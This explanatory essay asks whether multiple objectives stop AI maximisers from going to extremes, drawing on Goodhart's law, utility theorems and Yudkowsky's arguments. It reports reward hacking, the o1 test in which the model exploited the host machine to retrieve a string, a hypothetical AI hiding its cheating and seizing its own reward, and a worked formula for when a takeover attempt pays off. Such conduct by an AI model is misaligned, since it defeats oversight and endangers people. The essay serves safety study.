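# Does giving an AI several objectives keep it from going to extremes?

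## What it means to give an agent several objectives

Many AI systems learn by trying to earn a high score. A chess program gets points for winning, and a chatbot gets them for answers that people rate highly. The score never captures everything the system's designers care about, and a capable system that maximizes one such score may damage what it leaves out. One proposed remedy is to give the system several objectives, or to change its objectives as it learns, so that each limits how far the system pursues the others.

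The usual illustration of the danger is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* explains that such a machine can be a threat without any malice. It takes control of everything within reach because more matter and energy mean more paperclips, and it stops people from switching it off because it can't make paperclips while it is off. The question is whether the machine would be any safer if its makers had asked for paperclips, staples and human approval.

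Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, think giving an agent several objectives deserves serious work. They argue that an agent that maximises only human happiness might confine people in a comfortable cage, and that a further objective for human autonomy would count against that plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on AI risk since the early 2000s, holds that the number of goals makes no difference. The dispute is hard to settle as stated because "several objectives" can mean at least four different arrangements, and a machine can go to extremes in at least three ways, which have different causes and probably different solutions.

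### Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

Consider a household robot that cooks and cleans. Its *objective* is whatever it tries to bring about, or whatever its designers score it on, such as a clean kitchen. A *reward function* scores behaviour during training, for example by giving the robot a point for each plate it washes. A *utility function* ranks outcomes, and might rank a house with dinner ready and dusty floors above one with clean floors and no dinner. A *maximiser* picks whichever available action scores highest. The robot would be a maximiser if it compared every way of spending the evening and chose the top-scoring one, but not if it settled for any edible dinner.

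Nobody can define "clean" exactly, so designers use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as "the camera sees no mess". A *reward model* is a proxy that a program learns from examples. People rate photographs of kitchens, the program learns to predict their ratings, and its predictions become the robot's reward. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough average error guarantees good behaviour, but that for any fixed level of error there are realistic datasets on which the model tests well and still rewards poor behaviour. This happens because training leads the robot towards kitchens unlike those in the photographs.

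*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops tracking its goal once someone optimises the measure hard. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot. The robot normally uses bleach in proportion to how much it cleans, so a designer might reward it for using bleach. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain instead of cleaning.

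Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind such failures:

- **Regressional.** If the score equals true cleanliness plus random error, the top-scoring kitchen probably owes part of its score to a lucky error.
- **Extremal.** A relationship that held in ordinary kitchens breaks down in very strange ones.
- **Causal.** Someone acts on the measure without touching the goal, like a teacher who alters grades.
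- **Adversarial.** Another agent with its own goals games the measure.

"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" regards the regressional form of the law as unavoidable for any inexact measure. Its theory covers a single metric, but the paper notes that several metrics follow similar dynamics, so adding measures does not by itself prevent the problem.

### Four arrangements

The most familiar arrangement gives the agent *several goals at once*. The robot receives one score for meals and another for clean rooms, and a combination rule (a formula such as a weighted sum) turns the two into one number. In the standard formal version, given in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective, and a function maps the list to a single value. If the designers do not yet know which function they want, the agent can prepare a set of behaviours,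 each best under a different choice of function.

Suppose the robot has ten working hours a week, and each meal or room takes one hour. Ten meals and no rooms, seven meals and three rooms, and five of each lie on the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Four meals and four rooms do not, because two hours go unused. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) defines multi-objective alignment for language models as the ability to train against several independent reward signals and approximate the whole front instead of one fixed compromise.

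A commenter on the essay by Smith and colleagues argued that an agent that computes a list of scores and then applies a formula to them has a single, complicated objective. For weighted sums, this is mathematically true. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) notes that a single reward function can always replace a weighted sum of several, so in theory the mixture gains nothing, although in practice it often performs better because designers find the parts easier to specify. The commenter still saw two real advantages in separate scores, since people can inspect them and can change the formula while the agent is running. These advantages help whoever supervises the agent, but they don't change what a maximiser does with its current formula.

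*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) goes further and argues that building a general AI to maximise one number makes bad outcomes much more likely, and that designers should use explicit lists of rewards instead. If the reply about weighted sums is right, any gain in safety has to come from how designers combine the rewards or from what people can do with the list.

Another approach is to *alternate goals during training*. The robot earns points only for cooking one week and only for cleaning the next. No formula ever trades meals against rooms, so the robot's final behaviour depends on what it retains from each week's training. It may keep both habits or lose one. It may also learn to detect which week it is in and behave accordingly, which would be a *conditional policy*. In a related case, Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes two conflicting kinds of chatbot training.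 One uses feedback that rewards good and decent answers. The other uses automatically graded tasks that reward success and can teach cheating along with skill.

An *ensemble* consists of several estimates of one goal. For example, three cameras, or three separately trained reward models, might each estimate whether the kitchen is clean. Amodei and colleagues proposed this as "multiple rewards", which helps explain why people confuse it with having several goals. They suggested taking the average or the minimum of the scores, and warned that every estimate may be wrong about some bad behaviour in the same way. Disagreement between estimates means something different from disagreement between goals. If two cameras disagree about whether the kitchen is clean, at least one of them is wrong. But if a robot has to cook a meal and clean a room, a high meal score and a low room score may both be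 accurate, because the robot spent its time cooking.

Finally, designers can attach *a penalty or a limit* to a goal. The robot earns points for dinner and loses points in proportion to how much else it changes, so that it does not knock over a vase on the quickest route to the stove. Amodei and colleagues penalise change in general because a designer cannot list everything the robot should leave undisturbed. They also considered giving the agent a fixed budget of impact and capping the total reward it can collect. The boundary between this arrangement and the first is blurry. Smith and colleagues treat a task with an impact penalty as a case of two objectives, in which the safety objective usually has the higher priority.

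### Three kinds of extreme

*Imbalance* means that an agent puts nearly all its effort into one objective and neglects the others. Suppose the robot again has ten hours, and earns three points for a meal and two for a clean room. Ten meals earn 30 points, five of each earn 25, and ten rooms earn 20, so the robot cooks ten meals and never cleans. It stays within its allotted hours, and every meal it counts is a real meal. If the owners would trade a clean room for a meal at that rate, the score contains no mistake. If they would hate living in the dirt, the fault lies in the formula that adds the counts, since the counts themselves are accurate.

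*Unlimited pursuit* means that the combined objective always rewards using more resources, however the agent divides them. Score the robot instead by the smaller of its two counts. Ten meals and no clean rooms now earn nothing, while five of each earn five points, so a maximiser will keep the two in balance. But six of each beat five, and sixty beat six. A robot with the means would take over the neighbours' kitchens, and then their houses, to have more rooms to clean. Imagine an owner who runs a soup kitchen and truly wants as many meals and clean rooms as she can get, whatever the cost to others. The score then matches her wishes exactly, and the neighbours lose their homes anyway. (For an owner who cared about the neighbours, the same behaviour would also be a failure of the proxy.)

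*Proxy failure* occurs when raising the measured objective gives the designers less of what they wanted. Suppose the robot's score stops rising once it has cooked five meals and its camera sees no mess in five rooms. The robot can meet both goals in full, and it gains nothing by using the neighbours' houses. But after cooking the meals, it throws sheets over the mess to hide it. Amodei and colleagues make the same point about capping reward, which can rule out extreme strategies with enormous payoffs but can't stop a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt.

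Omissions do similar damage. An extra objective can help, but a small change can undo the help, as an example from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows. A robot can clean any selection of the attic, bedroom and kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at one point. In the paper, a proxy is *hackable* if some change in behaviour can raise the proxy score while lowering the true reward.

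| What the owner values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | What the proxy rewards | Hackable? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | No choice of rooms gains on the proxy and loses on the true reward |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy prefers attic and bedroom (2.5) to the kitchen alone (3) |

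Adding the bedroom to the proxy repairs it, even though the kitchen is still missing. In the last row the proxy covers every room but still fails, because it weights the rooms equally and the owner cares more about the kitchen. The safe cases also depend on the robot having a short list of fixed options. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the agent can choose among all possible behaviours, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. They acknowledge that this standard is demanding, since a hackable proxy can go wrong but will not necessarily do so in a particular training run.

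Deployed models differ widely in how often they engage in *reward hacking*, which means getting the score without doing the task. The security company Gray Swan tested agents for it in 25 scenarios in late 2026. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

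### The training objective and the learned goal

So far the robot has pursued exactly the score its designers wrote, but a trained system may not. Developers choose the training objective, but *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) points out that they cannot directly specify any objective the system develops inside itself. Training only selects for behaviour that scored well on the training data. *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives a minimal example. A small network is rewarded for choosing the left of two levers and learns to choose it. After training stops, someone swaps the levers, and the network still chooses left because training reinforced that choice without making the network seek reward.

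More capable agents can carry whole goals over in this way. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was correct. But during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this *goal misgeneralisation* and distinguishes it from *goal misspecification*, in which the training objective itself is wrong. The paperclip story can be read either way. Many people think it is about a machine that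 someone told to make paperclips, but Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a machine whose training left it with an arbitrary goal that nobody chose.

So an agent may not learn the same number of goals as it had objectives in training. If the robot is trained both to make meals and to clean rooms, in a house where only the kitchen gets dirty, it might just learn to work in the kitchen, and leave a filthy bedroom alone in a new house. A single objective can also produce several goals. Langosco and colleagues point to evolution, which selected only for reproductive fitness but produced people who care more about food and love than about their number of descendants. Anyone who claims that a mixture is safe therefore has to examine separately what a maximiser of the combined score would do and what the trained system has learned to pursue.

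Evidence from large language models shows how hard the second is to predict. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant for one optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward unintentionally favoured metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Yet as the habit grew during training with the Nerdy instructions, it grew by nearly the same proportion without them. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, found something closer to the reverse. They trained a model on tasks with exploitable scoring. It would cheat and attack other systems to satisfy a grader, but appeared well behaved in tests with no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving.

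## The argument that an agent with many goals still goes to extremes

In a social media post aimed at people who call the paperclip maximiser "monomaniacal", Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would produce the same result whether it wanted paperclips, paperclips and staples, or a hundred things. He talks about one goal because counting expected paperclips is easier to explain than adding two points per paperclip, three per staple, a thousand per giant mechanical clock and a hundred further terms that level off at different rates. He assumes only that none of the terms stands for galaxies of conscious beings who enjoy life and care about each other. He added that people also want many things, but would look just as single-minded to a creature that cared only about sorting dust into heaps with a prime number of specks.

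Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develop the point on a page titled *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish two kinds of preference. A *satiable preference* is one that limited resources can fully meet. For example, a diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but won't want to hoard oxygen canisters once there. An *insatiable preference*, such as the wish to make the world better, always leaves more to do. Someone with both kinds still has a use for every extra resource, so the combination is insatiable.

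The full argument has five premises:

1. A consistent agent with a mix of goals acts as if it had one utility function covering them all.
2. A capable enough agent maximises that function, or comes close.
3. At least one goal in the mix is insatiable.
4. More resources always help with that goal.
5. Nothing in the mix protects people well enough to stop the agent from taking what they need.

If all five hold, an agent whose goals leave out human welfare will pursue them without limit, taking the land, energy and materials that people live on. It might still balance those goals against each other, for example by dividing a galaxy's resources quite evenly between making paperclips and making staples.

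### How many goals become one utility function

Support for the first premise comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns choices between *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four conditions, and *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* gives plain versions of the last two:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
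- **Transitivity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then mixing the same chance of some third lottery into both leaves A's mixture better than B's.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B. No outcome is so good or so bad that it swamps every probability.

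An agent meets all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as on a temperature scale.

The theorem doesn't specify how the single function relates to the agent's separate goals. For that, people turn to a result about groups. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi asked how the preferences of a society should depend on those of its members. He assumed that each member and the society as a whole satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives a compact formal version. The conclusion is that the social utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual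 ones, plus a constant:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + c

This follows from linear algebra. Expected utility is a linear function of the probabilities in a lottery, and a linear function that never changes unless at least one of several others does must be a weighted sum of those others. If society only has to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, some weights can be zero or negative. If society must also rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does, the weights can be chosen so that none are negative.

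The same result applies to a machine if its goals take the place of the members of society. If the agent is consistent, and is indifferent whenever two lotteries have the same expected score on every goal, then it maximises a weighted sum of the scores. The result still holds approximately if the agent violates this condition slightly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if a group violates the Pareto conditions by no more than a given amount, its utility function lies within half that amount of some weighted sum of its members' utilities.

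But larger departures are possible without making an agent inconsistent. Suppose the household robot, whose score is the smaller of its two counts, meals and clean rooms, can choose between a sure five of each and a coin toss between ten meals with no rooms and ten rooms with no meals. Both options give five expected meals and five expected rooms, so they have the same expected value under every weighted sum of the counts. The robot values the sure option at 5 and the coin toss at 0, so it breaks Harsanyi's condition, but it still satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

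This matters for the third premise, that one insatiable goal makes the whole mixture insatiable. The premise holds if the robot adds its scores, because the sum keeps rising when one score levels off and the other keeps rising. But suppose the robot maximizes the smaller of its two scores, and its score for rooms stops at five. The smaller score can then never exceed five, however many meals the robot cooks. This robot has one utility function and a goal that never satiates, but once both scores reach five, it can't raise its utility any further.

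Completeness is also a strong condition. An agent may have no settled view on how many clean rooms a meal is worth, and may leave some options unranked without being indifferent between them. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, represent such an agent by a set of utility functions. The agent prefers A to B only if every function in the set agrees. They show that the group's preferences then follow from a set of aggregation rules that are utilitarian in a generalised sense. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add a principle for cases in which some members reserve judgment. Under this principle, whichever utility function is picked for each member, there is a social utility function that is a weighted sum of those picked.

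Incompleteness therefore defeats the first premise as stated, but it may not change the outcome. Suppose one of the robot's functions gives three points for a meal and two for a room, and the other reverses those numbers. The robot can't rank six meals and four rooms against four meals and six rooms. But both functions score sixty of each above six of each, so the robot still prefers to take the neighbours' houses. The outcome changes only if one of its functions counts the neighbours' loss heavily. Then the robot no longer prefers to take the houses. If its other function ignores the neighbours, it doesn't prefer to leave the houses alone either, and what it does will depend on how it chooses between options it can't rank.

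### Why the second premise needs more than a theorem

A utility function can describe almost any behaviour. A robot that does nothing but twitch is harmless, yet it perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches at each moment and 0 to all others. Useful machines can be described the same way. A trading program might get a point whenever it copies what a skilled trader would do, provided the action is legal, and a point for making no trade when the skilled trader would break the law. That program would also be maximising a utility function, but it would have no reason to take over the stock exchange.

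So the theorems alone don't show that an agent will go to extremes. The argument also assumes that the agent's function is mainly about the state of the world, rather than its own conduct or some small domain, and that the agent optimizes it strongly. Chess programs are a mild counterexample, since they play far above human level by searching through legal moves and don't try to win by breaking into the opponent's computer.

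One reason to expect something worse is the way models are trained. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* describes a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into software and retrieve a hidden string. The software failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control program on the host machine, and used it to start a new copy of the software with a command that printed the string. Nobody had trained o1 to do this specifically, but OpenAI had rewarded chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, which taught the model to notice errors, backtrack and try other approaches. Yudkowsky thinks that training a model to solve hard problems also makes it tenacious in general, and that companies will keep paying for tenacity because they want AI that can cure cancer.

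The episode is good evidence that the model persists within a task, but weaker evidence that it would seek resources without limit. The model took a route its testers hadn't intended, but it did so to finish an assignment, and the report of the test doesn't describe it gathering resources afterwards.

A second reason is simplicity. Yudkowsky expects a utility function that covers an agent's whole picture of the world to be simpler than one with extra machinery limiting it in space, time and effort. If training produces a messy function with a hundred pieces, at least one piece probably covers enough of the world that spending a little more energy always raises its score slightly. He thinks that is enough reason for the agent to enclose the Sun in a shell of solar collectors.

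One answer is to build an agent that stops at "good enough", called a *satisficer*. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such an agent is unstable. A lazy person might create a hard-working servant if doing so were easy, and a lazy AI might likewise build an energetic successor or edit out its own laziness. This shows only that a satisficer might build a maximiser, not that it would. If tidying one room and building a machine to tidy every room are both good enough, the agent has no reason to favour the machine. The danger is that it has no reason to avoid the machine either, and for a very capable agent the two may be about equally easy.

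Developers could train against this by penalising an AI for doing more than a job requires. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, also from the supplement, predicts that this would be a superficial fix that fails once the system can reflect on itself and change. On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their reasoning about satiable and insatiable preferences is a simplification. They say the deeper reason, which is harder to convey, is that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing it a little and then stopping. That is a hypothesis about which minds training tends to produce, and neither von Neumann and Morgenstern nor Harsanyi proved anything about it. An agent whose goals shift with its circumstances would not fit it neatly.

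### Three ways never to be satisfied

Suppose an agent cares about the state of the world and pursues its goals hard, but most of those goals need no more than the output of one nuclear power plant. Yudkowsky and Soares describe three ways such an agent could still want everything.

The simplest way for an agent with many goals to go to extremes is for one of those goals to have no ceiling. On this argument, messier goals make that more likely, because each extra goal is another chance for one to be unlimited. If each goal independently had a 5% chance of being unlimited, an agent with a hundred goals would have a 99.4% chance of having at least one unlimited goal. Independence is doubtful, however, since the same training process shapes all of a system's goals and might give most of them limits or none of them.

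Uncertainty can also lead an agent to extremes. Suppose an AI's only goal is to paint one car red. After painting it, the AI can never be completely certain that the car is red, so it can always spend more energy on checking.

The last is permanent defence. The AI may want the car to stay red forever, which would give it reason to build fortifications against anyone who might repaint it, including aliens who might arrive in millions of years.

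A time limit weakens the last two routes considerably. If a robot's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk within the next ten minutes, nothing it does after that can affect whether it succeeds. "As soon as possible" would not work as well, because the robot might deliver the milk promptly and then keep checking that it had been delivered. The goal has to be limited in both amount and time. A yearly quota of ten million paperclips is an intermediate case. Seizing the Earth to recount this year's paperclips could provoke a fight that ruins next year's production, so the agent has a reason to hold back. But because the quota recurs forever, the agent also has a reason to protect its factory forever. If an agent's objective is a sum of several goals, a single open-ended one gives it a reason to keep acting after the time limits on the others have passed.

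*Discounting*, which means giving less weight to later outcomes, mainly keeps an agent from going to extremes over distant threats. Suppose an agent values each year's output at 90% of the previous year's. Output a million years away then counts for practically nothing, so the agent won't prepare for aliens. But it may still seize power if it can do so quickly. If it must stop producing for five years to take over, it comes out ahead as long as its output afterwards is at least 1.7 times what it was before. If the takeover lasts fifty years, output has to rise about 194-fold. A superintelligence might expect a far larger gain than either.

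The argument from doubt is also weaker than it looks if acting carries any risk. If the AI is 99.9999% sure that the car is red, perfect certainty would improve its prospects by one part in a million. Seizing the planet's computers to run further checks is therefore a bad bet if it carries more than about a one-in-a-million risk that someone destroys the car in the struggle. Having several goals makes re-checking even less worthwhile, because energy spent re-checking one goal can't be used for the others.

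Yudkowsky and Soares don't think people would be safe even if every goal had a limit. An AI might be satisfied only after using a whole solar system. It might see people as rivals for those resources, or as a threat because they could build a rival superintelligence. Or it might need only modest resources but start collecting them on Earth, where it begins, and make the planet uninhabitable without aiming to. They compare this to people's effect on chimpanzees, which are endangered partly because people want land and wood, even though many people care about them and few wish them harm. On this view, an insatiable goal is sufficient for disaster but not necessary, so the argument depends more on whether the AI cares about people at all.

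### When taking over is worth the risk

More resources may always help an insatiable goal, but getting them can fail. An agent deciding whether to seize power has to compare three values: what it gets by staying under human control, what it gets if it succeeds, and what it gets if it tries and fails. It gains from trying only if its chance of success is higher than

(stay − fail) / (succeed − fail)

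The shape of the utility function then matters a great deal. In Yudkowsky's definition of a *Paperclip maximizer*, utility is linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by how long each lasts, so a billion times as many paperclips are a billion times as good. Other functions are *bounded*, meaning their value never passes a ceiling. More resources can still always be better under a bounded function, but the gains become tiny. If r units of resources are worth r/(1 + r), for example, going from 99 units to 999 raises the value only from 0.99 to 0.999, and no amount raises it above 1.

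The table works through four invented agents. Each can try to multiply its resources enormously, and each ends up with zero if it fails.

| Agent's utility | Stay | Succeed | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in resources | 1 | 1,000,000,000 | Over 1 in a billion |
| Bounded, poorly satisfied | 0.10 | 1 | Over 10% |
| Bounded, nearly satisfied | 0.99 | 1 | Over 99% |
| Nearly satisfied, plus a linear goal with a weight of 0.001 | 0.991 | 1,000,001 | Over about 1 in a million |

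The second and third agents are just as insatiable as the first, yet the nearly satisfied one would refuse a gamble with a 95% chance of success. The last row supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because a tiny weight on one unbounded goal is enough to bring back most of the recklessness. Their argument is therefore strongest when some component is unbounded, or when the AI is so capable that it runs almost no risk, since an agent that is certain of success takes over in every row.

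Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a practical proposal for the cases in between, where an AI might gain from a takeover but could well fail. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, points out that some unintended preferences would be easy to satisfy. For example, an AI might want a high score from its grader, and developers can give it that score without letting it affect the model they deploy. Refusing would be like refusing to feed someone. Good people get hungry too, and most people would steal if they had no other way to eat.

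The essay illustrates the danger with "Alex", an AI in a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Alex wants reward and sometimes cheats to get it. The developers catch some of the cheating and train against it, which selects for versions of Alex that hide their cheating better. After enough rounds the developers see no misbehaviour, and Alex eventually seizes control of its own reward. Under Redwood's proposal, the developers would instead find out what Alex wants and provide it at the end of each task, as long as they had not caught Alex undermining them. They could add a small bonus for good work.

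To find the right payment, the developers offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, for example, a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wants most, with a neutral outcome otherwise. They adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent. An AI with only inexpensive wants should then refuse to attempt a takeover unless its chance of success exceeds 99% multiplied by its confidence that the developers will keep paying. This makes trust very important, because the threshold falls to 49.5% if the AI thinks the developers are only 50% likely to honour the deal.

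The essay describes two informal trials in which Claude Opus 4.6 was offered a sure $50 donation to charity or a 90% chance of some other inexpensive thing it wanted. The model chose the donation once and declined to choose the other time, and it generally denied having preferences of this kind. The denial could be true, or the model could have learned that admitting to such preferences looks bad. Redwood considers this uncertainty the main obstacle to the plan. A satisfied AI might also become lazy, and training it out of laziness might make it harder to satisfy.

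The most relevant problem arises when an AI has both kinds of preference. Redwood considers an AI that is 90% easily satisfied and 10% ambitious in a way its developers don't want. Once the developers have met the easy wants, only the ambition is left to drive its choices, so it in effect becomes fully ambitious. This is the same arithmetic Yudkowsky and Soares use. But Redwood adds that such an AI would be much more afraid of getting caught than a purely ambitious one, because it would have something to lose. Suppose the easy wants are worth 0.9 and the ambition is worth at most 0.1. An AI that gets nothing from its developers, and loses nothing by failing, would gamble on any chance of success. An AI whose easy wants are already met would need a chance above 90%, because failing would lose it the 0.9 it already has.

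That is a benefit of mixed goals, and the slogan that satiable plus insatiable equals insatiable obscures it. The benefit depends on the AI being uncertain of winning and on its ambition being bounded, since otherwise the fourth row of the table applies. Redwood finds it "somewhat implausible" that a vastly superhuman AI would stay content under human control unless it were already mostly aligned with human aims. The essay proposes satisfying earlier systems as a way to get honest help from them, perhaps including help with aligning later ones.

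### Whether a small concern for people would be enough

The last premise, that none of the AI's goals protects people, may seem too strong, since protecting them would take so little energy. Yudkowsky himself calculates that Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI that enclosed the Sun could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of its energy. Keeping everyone alive could take even less, since a human body runs on about 100 watts and the whole population on about 800 gigawatts.

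Yudkowsky answers that an AI won't give up even a small share of its resources for something it doesn't want. The businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is about $77, but he won't give a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it. Yudkowsky also doesn't expect trade to save people. Comparative advantage in economics shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but it assumes that both countries go on existing. It doesn't show that people could use Earth's sunlight to make something an AI would value more than what it could make with that sunlight itself. After cars arrived, the work horses could do was no longer worth enough to cover the cost of their hay.

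This is a convincing reply to anyone who relies on the size of the solar system, but it doesn't settle what happens if the AI cares about people slightly. Suppose the AI maximizes a weighted sum of goals in which human welfare has a weight of one billionth. If the value of each goal grows in direct proportion to the resources spent on it, the AI puts everything into the goal that yields the most value per unit of resources, and people probably get nothing. If the value grows logarithmically, each goal receives a share equal to its weight, and people get about twice the energy that now reaches Earth. With suitable diminishing returns, then, an AI that cares very little about people could still leave them enough to live on.

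Several AI safety researchers think an AI is fairly likely to have such a concern. People care a little about weaker creatures, and not only because they like looking at attractive animals. Many would make a small sacrifice so that actual cows could get what they want. People are also the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, so it would be rash to treat this trait as a fluke. An AI trained on human writing might acquire some of it. Researchers who hold this view can still be very worried about AI. One of them puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and objects only to treating death as the near-certain result of indifference.

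Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also part of the supplement. They doubt that an AI would pick up a value just because its training text mentions it. But they mainly argue that having some human values is different from having all of them at a low weight. Suppose an AI had every human value except the love of novelty. It might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. Although this AI would have almost all human values, more resources would not give it the missing one.

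Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that preferences distort one another. People who want to preserve nature might still, given the power, edit out parasites that eat animals alive and mosquitoes that kill children. An AI with a slight wish to preserve people might likewise edit people to suit its other tastes. Even a wish for "free people getting what they want" has many readings. The AI could grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It could also count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. They offer these examples to show how much the phrase leaves open, and expect that an AI won't care even this much.

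The examples seriously weaken the idea that any humanlike tendency is enough to prevent extremes. They are less effective against a preference for helping people in ways those people accept. An AI with that preference could ask people about its plan and, if the plan horrified them, try something else or leave them alone. The reply is that consent is an unreliable safeguard too. Giving people sudden power without wisdom could ruin them even while fulfilling every wish they expressed, much as a teenager might commit permanently to a foolish philosophy. Yet that mistake is less extreme than using people for their atoms, and an AI that worried about making it would have a reason to do less.

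In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that nobody would have to list every human value and fix its weight. In principle, an AI could have a goal that refers to people and whatever they are trying to achieve, or would be if they were wiser. They think present training methods are much too crude to instil such a goal reliably, but that humanity might solve this engineering problem given time.

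The dispute therefore depends on how likely each goal is to include the right kind of protective concern. Yudkowsky compares the hope that one of a hundred goals will be the right one to the hope that one of a hundred monkeys will type out Shakespeare. Each attempt has almost no chance, so a hundred are practically no better than one. He accepts that training on human text improves the odds, but replies that monkeys who typed in realistic English letter patterns would also be much more likely to produce Shakespeare, and would still never do it. The comparison assumes that the right kind of concern is as specific as a play. If each goal had a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it, a hundred independent goals would give a chance of about 9.5%. If each had a one-in-a-trillion chance, a hundred would give one in ten billion. Extra goals raise the chance of protective concern just as they raise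 the chance of an insatiable preference. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that only the second increase matters because they think insatiable goals are common and the right kind of concern is extremely rare.

An AI that gave only a tiny weight to protecting humanity would also leave humanity only a tiny share of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would still be a tragedy on a cosmic scale if an AI confined humanity to a terrarium and used all but a billionth of the universe for something worthless.

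## Weighted sums, diminishing returns and minimum levels

The formula that combines a maximiser's goals largely determines whether it shares its resources among them or spends everything on one. Suppose an agent has 100 units of material and can turn each into one unit of good A or one unit of good B. Its designers want both, and give A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4.

The simplest rule adds the weighted amounts, 0.6a + 0.4b. Each unit of material then adds 0.6 to the total if made into A and 0.4 if made into B, however much of either the agent already has, so the agent makes 100 of A and none of B. The weights set how much a unit of A counts relative to a unit of B, not a 60–40 split between them. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would give the same result, and swapping them would give 100 of B and none of A.

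Designers could add weighted logarithms instead, 0.6 ln a + 0.4 ln b. Logarithms have diminishing returns, so going from 1 unit to 2 raises the score as much as going from 50 to 100. An extra unit of A adds about 0.6/a to the score, and an extra unit of B adds about 0.4/b. The agent moves material to whichever adds more until the two are equal, which happens at 60 of A and 40 of B. Maximizing the product a^0.6 × b^0.4 gives the same split, because its logarithm is the weighted sum above.

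If the score is the smaller of the two amounts, the agent makes 50 of each and the weights have no effect. Putting the weights inside the minimum can lead the agent to make less of the good with the higher weight. An agent that maximises the smaller of 0.6a and 0.4b makes 40 of A and 60 of B, because those amounts make the two terms equal.

| What the agent maximises | With 100 units | With 1,000 units |
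|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of amounts | 100 of A, 0 of B | 1,000 of A, 0 of B |
| Weighted sum of logarithms | 60 of A, 40 of B | 600 of A, 400 of B |
| The smaller amount | 50 of A, 50 of B | 500 of A, 500 of B |
| Minus the squared distance from targets of 10 and 10 | 10 of A, 10 of B | 10 of A, 10 of B |

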